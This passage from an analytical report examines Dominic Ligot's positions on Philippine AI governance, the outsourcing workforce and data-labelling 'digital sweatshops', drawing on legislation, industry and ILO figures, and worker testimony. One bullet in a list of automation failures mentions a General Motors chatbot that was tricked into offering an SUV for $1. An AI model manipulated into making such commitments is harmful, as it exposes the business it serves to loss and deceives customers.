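The organisers' claim of a consensus against a mega law is doubtful, because the Commission on Human Rights took part and its position paper calls for a mother bill. Several other participants were close to Ligot. He co-founded the analytics association, whose director offered its members as "testbeds" for new rules, and he chairs a committee at the AI business association. Companies may well have useful experience, but they also have an interest in light regulation.

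The forum's plan also differs from Ligot's column, which asked Congress to amend statutes. The forum backed executive orders, which are quicker but weaker. A president can direct government departments by order, but generally needs a statute to create a new crime or give a borrower a new right against a private lender.

The Philippines is unlikely to build a rival to ChatGPT. At late-2024 prices, even 1,000 top AI chips would cost $20 million to $30 million before electricity and staff, and leading models typically need far more chips than that. It would be more realistic to adapt freely available foreign models to Tagalog, Cebuano and other local languages, and to run them on computers in the country. That would give Filipinos more control over their data and how the systems behave, but they would still depend on foreign chips and on foreign companies continuing to release their models.

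The account of the forum includes no budget. Bañez is more specific about who should pay, suggesting that Congress fund a public alternative to corporate AI.

Small projects also need steady funding. At the forum, CirroLytix's chief executive, Claire Tayco, said that much university research ends up in "pilot graveyards". The science department seems to agree. It opened a national centre for AI research on 26 February, and the head of the institute behind it said earlier projects had too often relied on temporary funding or particular teams, according to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program*.

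Keeping data in the country is not enough for sovereignty either. In July 2026 the government issued Executive Order 119, which requires its sensitive data to be stored locally. But a lawyer quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *New EO sets gov’t data residency rules* (2026) cautioned that local storage does not necessarily protect data held by American cloud companies from lawful demands by foreign authorities.

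### The rankings he cites

Ligot supports the "fast adopters" half of his slogan with international rankings, but the figures have changed from one account to the next. The table compares Go's report of Ligot's 2024 talk with two of Ligot's columns, one on the AI "crossroads" (September 2025) and *Filipino Talent Is Not the Problem, Our Institutions Are* (December 2025).

| Source he names | October 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
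|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes Institute, digital or AI readiness | 82nd of 124 | 82nd of 124 | Not cited |
| Oxford Insights, government AI readiness | "70 plus" of 80 | 65th of 193 | Named without a figure |
| World Bank or Writerbuddy, web traffic to AI services | 4th (World Bank) | 4th (Writerbuddy) | 4th, for ChatGPT (World Bank) |
| Electronics Hub | 1st in use per person, by outsourcing companies | 1st in search interest | Not cited |
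| LinkedIn, alone or with Microsoft | 86% of knowledge workers use AI | 86% of knowledge workers | 86% of Filipinos on LinkedIn |

Some of the 2024 versions may be the columnist's mistakes. The differences matter because a rank in the seventies out of 80 is close to the bottom, while 65th of 193 is about a third of the way down. Ligot gives no year for any of these rankings, so they are not a reliable guide to where the country stands in late 2026.

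In the December column he dismisses readiness rankings because they measure institutions, and prefers data on what people do. Such data is better suited to showing whether Filipinos like using AI than whether the country can build it, as he wants, which takes electricity, research money and working institutions. The 86% figure also covers only knowledge workers, and it comes from a company that sells AI tools and from that company's subsidiary. Salceda raised another doubt at the 2024 forum, saying that AI use by outsourcing companies may not reflect "indigenous" use by Filipinos.

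### What the government has done

Congress has largely taken the approach Ligot advised against. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz, 2026) counts at least 50 AI-related bills and resolutions. One of the broadest, *House Bill No. 13*, would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, define the roles of government agencies and punish certain uses of AI. In March 2026, a House working group began discussing how to combine several such bills, but none had become law by April.

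A few bills fit his approach better. House Bill 5323 would amend the Anti-Bullying Act of 2013 to cover AI-generated content, according to Mondaq's *Philippines seeks to find a footing in AI regulation*. The bill follows his method, though the Act is not among the four laws he names.

The executive branch has moved faster. On 9 June 2026 DICT and the Civil Service Commission issued a circular on ethical AI in government. It sets requirements on governance, accountability and data protection, and agencies must ensure their suppliers meet the same standards (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This fits Ligot's preference for using existing agencies, but it does not help the woman whose private lender refused her a loan.

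On 12 November, Marcos signed Executive Order 131, which adopts a national framework for AI governance and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports to him. The framework covers ethics, standards and assurance, risk-based policy tools, and resources, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council* (2026). The president's executive secretary chairs the council. Its other members come from departments such as science, labor, education and finance, except for one private-sector representative whom the president appoints, according to TechPinas' *Philippines Establishes National AI Governance Framework* (2026).

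Much of this resembles what Ligot and the forum asked for. Marcos used an executive order, kept the existing agencies and included technical standards in the framework. The council could also help with the gaps between agencies that worry supporters of a general law. But the council is a new body, and Ligot had argued for empowering existing ones. The order does not change his four laws, so the right to an explanation still depends on Congress.

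The resemblance does not show that he influenced the government. The June circular had existed in draft since April 2024, well before his column. The economic planning department was already finishing the governance framework by mid-2026. It had sent people to the February forum, and the organisers planned to submit their roadmap to the agencies in charge of AI strategy, so some influence is possible. But others made similar proposals. Ferrer and Tupaz suggested an executive order in June, and the president's business advisers proposed a national AI task force in August (Esguerra, 2026, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*). Ligot does not appear to have commented publicly on the order.

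## What does he expect AI to do to Filipino outsourcing and data-labelling jobs?

Ligot expects AI to change outsourcing jobs more than it eliminates them, if workers can retrain. The industry's continued growth supports him so far, but workers report that software has replaced people in one of the roles he expected AI to create. He does not appear to have made a forecast for data labelling, the paid work of sorting, marking or correcting data used to train AI, but he has called its workplaces "digital sweatshops".

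### Why the question matters in the Philippines

The outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Those employees are only about 4% of the country's workers, but the industry accounts for a larger share of the economy: 8.5% of GDP, according to *Philippine Call Centers Hit $42B as Agentic AI Splits Industry*, a blog post by the outsourcing vendor 365Outsource that credits the figure to the OECD. Around 75% of the industry's clients are in the United States, according to a World Bank report covered by Manila Bulletin (2025).

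Ligot spoke about these jobs partly as an officer of the employers' association, IBPAP. Inquirer's *How AI is changing call centers in the Philippines* named him as IBPAP's head of AI on 2 December 2024. The biographies under his columns from August 2025 onwards omit the post, but they list no other current job either, so they don't show whether he had left. His main figures came from IBPAP's members, and the association has an interest in persuading clients and investors that the industry has a future, though that does not make him wrong.

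### How his view developed

Ligot set out his first position around the end of 2024, in GMA News' *AI and the jobs question*. He saw general-purpose AI "not as a threat but as an opportunity", but accepted that it could automate customer service, data entry and other repetitive work. He thought the country's speed in adapting would determine whether AI destroyed livelihoods or spread prosperity.

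His evidence was a survey that IBPAP's president had presented at an industry summit. Because of AI, 8% of members had cut staff and 13% had added staff. 24% reported changes in job roles, and 26% said they needed significant retraining.

More companies grew than shrank, but that doesn't show whether total employment rose, because a company that dismisses 2,000 people counts the same as one that hires ten. The sample was also probably small. Business Day's *AI poses a threat to Filipino call centre workers* (2024) reports that IBPAP surveyed 60 companies that year. If these are the same results, about five companies had cut staff and about eight had added staff.

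Ligot cited the survey again in *AI and the Future of Philippine Jobs* (1 September 2025), this time writing that "nearly half" of the companies reported both shifting roles and a need for new skills. He seems to have added the 24% and the 26%, which is valid only if no company gave both answers.

Later that month he took a firmer line. In *AI and the Call Center Mirage* (2025), a column for investors, he argued that AI was not about to wipe out call centres. His main reason is that customers with a billing dispute or an outage want reassurance as well as an answer, and he thinks no AI has mastered empathy or context. He also gives examples of companies that oversold their automation or suffered for it:

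- Amazon's Fresh shops relied on workers in India, who watched customers on camera and stepped in when the software failed.
- The fast-food chain Del Taco needed offshore call centre staff to correct its "AI-driven" drive-through ordering.
- Someone tricked a General Motors chatbot into offering a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1.
- The payments company Klarna frustrated customers with its AI service.
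- Nate, a shopping start-up, collapsed amid accusations that its automation was a fraud.

These cases are good evidence that companies exaggerate and that people often do the work behind the scenes. They are weaker evidence about the future, because they all happened before the autumn of 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since. Many calls also need no empathy. A manager at the outsourcing company TDCX told Fortune (2025) that password resets had once made up 10% to 15% of its calls for one airline but were automated long ago.

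Ligot expects a hybrid model in which AI sorts inquiries, routes calls and looks up information, while people handle exceptions, complaints and upset customers. He says this model "doesn't eliminate jobs; it reshapes them", and that it creates roles in supervision, oversight and quality assurance.

But there can still be fewer jobs when people and AI work together. The economist JC Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. With that gain, 100 agents can do the work of 115, so the company needs 15% more work to keep them all. If its workload stays the same, about 87 agents can handle it, and the other 13 can lose their jobs even though a human still answers every call. Ligot's forecast therefore depends on demand, which he does not discuss. Lower costs might or might not bring in enough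 new clients.

By May 2026 he was more cautious. In *AI Skills Are Rising… But So Is Risk* (2026), he called the usual advice to learn AI good but "incomplete", because people also need somewhere to use their skills. Many local companies are at an early stage with AI and lack the systems to use advanced tools, so jobs may not keep up with the number of skilled people. They can look for work abroad or online, where they may earn more but will face more competition. He also wanted incentives for businesses to invest.

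This is a different worry from mass layoffs, and he did not withdraw what he had said about call centres. It is also hard to reconcile with his slogan that Filipinos are "fast adopters", unless he means that individuals have adopted AI faster than their employers.

He may have said more in between. The related columns listed beside Ligot's article on the AI "crossroads" include one from January 2026, "I Mentioned AI at Congress, Then the Internet Exploded Over Our Accents", and one from February whose title begins "I've Seen What AI Is About to Do to Call Centers" and continues with a warning that time is short. The list doesn't give authors' names, and alarming titles are not enough to show that he changed his mind.

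### What has happened to the jobs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, estimated in early 2026 that about 12.7 million Filipino jobs, more than one in four, were exposed to generative AI, meaning that it could affect them. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) reported exposure rates of 21% to 22% for Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

A job is exposed if AI can technically do some of its tasks. For example, software can now write the summary an agent has to produce after each call, so the agent's job is exposed, but someone still has to speak to the customer. The ILO cautions in Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026) that such measures do not predict whether a job will disappear, change or become more productive. Two ILO specialists told BusinessWorld that only 3% to 4% of the workforce is in the highest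 exposure category. That is still roughly 1.4 million to 1.8 million people.

Losses on that scale have not appeared. A later ILO study of Southeast Asia found no evidence so far of large-scale job losses, according to the agency's *AI may affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region*. Employment in highly exposed occupations had continued to grow, according to Changemakr Asia's *Nearly 80 Million ASEAN Workers Face Generative AI Exposure*.

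The Philippine industry's own figures also show growth. The table uses the contact centre trade association's data and forecasts, which Ayeng reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The 2026 figure for the whole industry is calculated from the forecast growth of 2.6%.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Original 2028 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, whole industry | 1.82 million | 1.89 million | 1.94 million | 2.5 million |
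| Workers, contact centres | 1.62 million | 1.68 million | 1.73 million | 2.3 million |
| Revenue, contact centres | $31.7 billion | $33.9 billion | $35.7 billion | $49 billion |

The association's president, Haidee Enriquez, said the growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement". The growth does rule out a collapse by the end of 2025, so Ligot was right to that extent. But as Punongbayan points out, companies can cut some positions while they add others, and they might have hired more people without AI. The totals also stop at 2025, and the table has only forecasts for 2026, a year of rapid progress in AI.

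The industry has also cut its best case for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects a target that was always too high, since reaching it would have required growth of 9.6% a year. Even the new figure looks demanding. If employment grows by 2.6% in 2026 as forecast, it will have to grow by about 5% in each of the next two years. AI is one possible obstacle, and another is that American politicians and regulators are considering measures to discourage companies from sending call centre work abroad.

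Global data fit Ligot's forecast less well. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest one. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call centre employment has stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT launched, while other office work has kept growing.

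The Philippines is adding workers while the world loses them, possibly because companies in rich countries are closing call centres at home and moving some of the remaining work to cheaper places. AI may help them do this. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when technology lowers language barriers. If companies are moving work this way, the Philippines is gaining a larger share of a shrinking business, which can go on for years but not indefinitely.

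Some Filipinos have already lost work. The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), which organises outsourcing workers, says companies replaced quality assurance staff with software that evaluates calls automatically. According to Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, hundreds were reassigned, dismissed or put on "floating status", meaning they stay on the payroll without work or pay. Ivan Peregrina, a former analyst, said in CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) that AI had replaced more than 70 people in his role, including two supervisors.

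These reports raise doubts about Ligot's forecast, because quality assurance and supervision are the jobs he expected the hybrid model to create. They are consistent with the industry's totals, since a few hundred jobs make little difference to a workforce of 1.9 million. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the jobs lost to AI.

The agents who remain may have to work harder. Companies now expect agents to finish some tasks in 170 seconds, down from 200, according to Davao Today. Renzo Bahala, who serves customers of an American credit card company, used to take 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now takes that many before lunch, the Inquirer reports. An AI assistant finds information for him, but AI also scores his tone, his pitch and how quickly he resolves each problem. "It's like we've become the robots," he said. His base pay has not changed.

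Ligot's phrase "reshapes jobs" could describe either this outcome or a promotion. A forecast of the number of jobs cannot show whether they are getting better, and the workers' accounts are more informative about that than his columns.

The pessimists' predictions have not come true so far either. According to a widely repeated 2024 projection, 300,000 Filipinos would lose their jobs to AI within five years, while 100,000 new jobs would appear. That would be a net loss of 200,000, about a tenth of the industry, although Davao Today quotes an academic who treats the 300,000 as the net figure. The industry added about 70,000 workers in 2025, but the projection runs until about 2029, so it is too early to dismiss it.

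### His remedies

Ligot's main remedy is broader retraining. He says many programmes prepare workers only for immediate needs, and he would also teach critical thinking, creativity and emotional intelligence, which he believes AI cannot replicate. He wants government, companies and schools to update the courses together as the technology changes. He later proposed Labor Code amendments that would require employers who automate jobs to provide retraining.

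He also wants credentials that workers can earn quickly. A call centre agent could earn a certificate within weeks in, say, checking AI-written answers, instead of going back to university for years. Ligot recognises that this could hurt people who cannot get the new certificates, especially outside the cities, where training and good internet access are scarcer. He therefore asks for public investment to bring AI tools and courses to rural areas, along with support for displaced workers.

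Ligot wants a million Filipinos trained in AI. The headline of the August 2025 interview, *Doc Ligot on AI* (2025), calls them "AI workers", but he spoke of people who can "build, use, or understand AI", not of a million jobs. If using AI is enough, the country has probably reached the goal already, since so many Filipinos use chatbots. If he means professional skills, the goal is very ambitious. Project SPARTA, the national programme he led, has taught data skills to a little over 40,000 people, so he would need about 25 times as many.

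In the same interview, Ligot said AI "can replace you or empower you, depending on how you engage with it". That puts much of the responsibility on the worker. BIEN's John Kyle Enero disagrees in an article by Guanzon (2026), *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*. He says outsourcing workers are used to constant training, but it brings them higher targets instead of higher pay and cannot guarantee their jobs. Peregrina's team could have understood AI well and still lost their positions, because their employer had found a cheaper way to check calls.

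BIEN has urged the government to strengthen retraining for workers whose jobs AI may affect, but it also wants workers to have a say when companies introduce AI. In October 2026 it lobbied for a bill against floating status. Ligot's amendments require human review of hiring and firing, but they would not cover floating status, because a company that puts someone on it has not formally fired them.

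Punongbayan objects by asking, "upskill into what?" He would tie public training to jobs that employers are trying to fill, and judge it by whether trainees find work, keep it and earn more. He also wants paid apprenticeships, because AI tends to take over the simple tasks that beginners learn from. Ligot's warning of May 2026 raises much the same question, but his proposals don't include a measure of this kind.

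Evidence from abroad suggests that call-centre workers find it hard to move into better jobs. Revelio Labs studied people who left call centres in middle-income countries and found that only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Revelio did not test retraining, so a good programme might do better. Still, Ligot's plan relies on large numbers of agents moving into better jobs, and he has not supplied evidence that they can.

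### Data labelling and the "digital sweatshops"

Ligot was much harsher about data labelling in 2023, before his hopeful columns on outsourcing. That August the Washington Post published *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'*, an investigation by Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato into Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. At least 10,000 Filipinos worked on it from home, internet cafes or crowded offices. They marked pedestrians in footage for self-driving cars, labelled pictures and edited text for chatbots.

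The reporters interviewed 36 current and former workers, and 34 said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished. One woman spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and received 30 cents. Many workers earned less than the minimum wage, which was then $6 to $10 a day depending on the region. Scale AI said payment delays and interruptions were extremely rare.

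The Post quoted Ligot, as an AI ethicist, calling these workplaces "digital sweatshops". The comparison is fair on pay, and it draws attention to workers AI users never see. But a labour inspector can visit a sweatshop because it has an owner and an address, whereas Remotasks treated its workers as freelancers and assigned their tasks from abroad. Ligot's later Labor Code amendments concern employers and employees, so they would probably do little for such workers unless the law first recognised them as employees.

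The work has remained insecure since then. In March 2024 Remotasks abruptly stopped offering tasks in Kenya, which showed how easily a platform can withdraw from a whole country. Scale AI prospered for a time, and in June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of it for about $14 billion. AI developers also increasingly want help from specialists, such as programmers and doctors, which leaves less work for people hired mainly because their labour is cheap.

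Some of the work has moved into ordinary outsourcing companies. The Inquirer describes a writer in Manila whose employer had her use ChatGPT to produce 20 articles a week in 2023, up from one. She and seven others in her team of ten then lost their jobs. She now checks AI-generated data for Meta at an Accenture call centre, which helps to improve the kind of technology that replaced her. A job with a large company is probably steadier than piecework on Remotasks.

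The contact centres' association lists "AI trainer" among its emerging roles, and the 100,000 new jobs in the 2024 projection were to include data curation, according to Scroll.in. Some of the jobs that are supposed to replace those lost to automation may therefore be better-organised versions of the work Ligot condemned. Their value to Filipinos will depend on pay and contracts, which he barely discusses in his columns on retraining.
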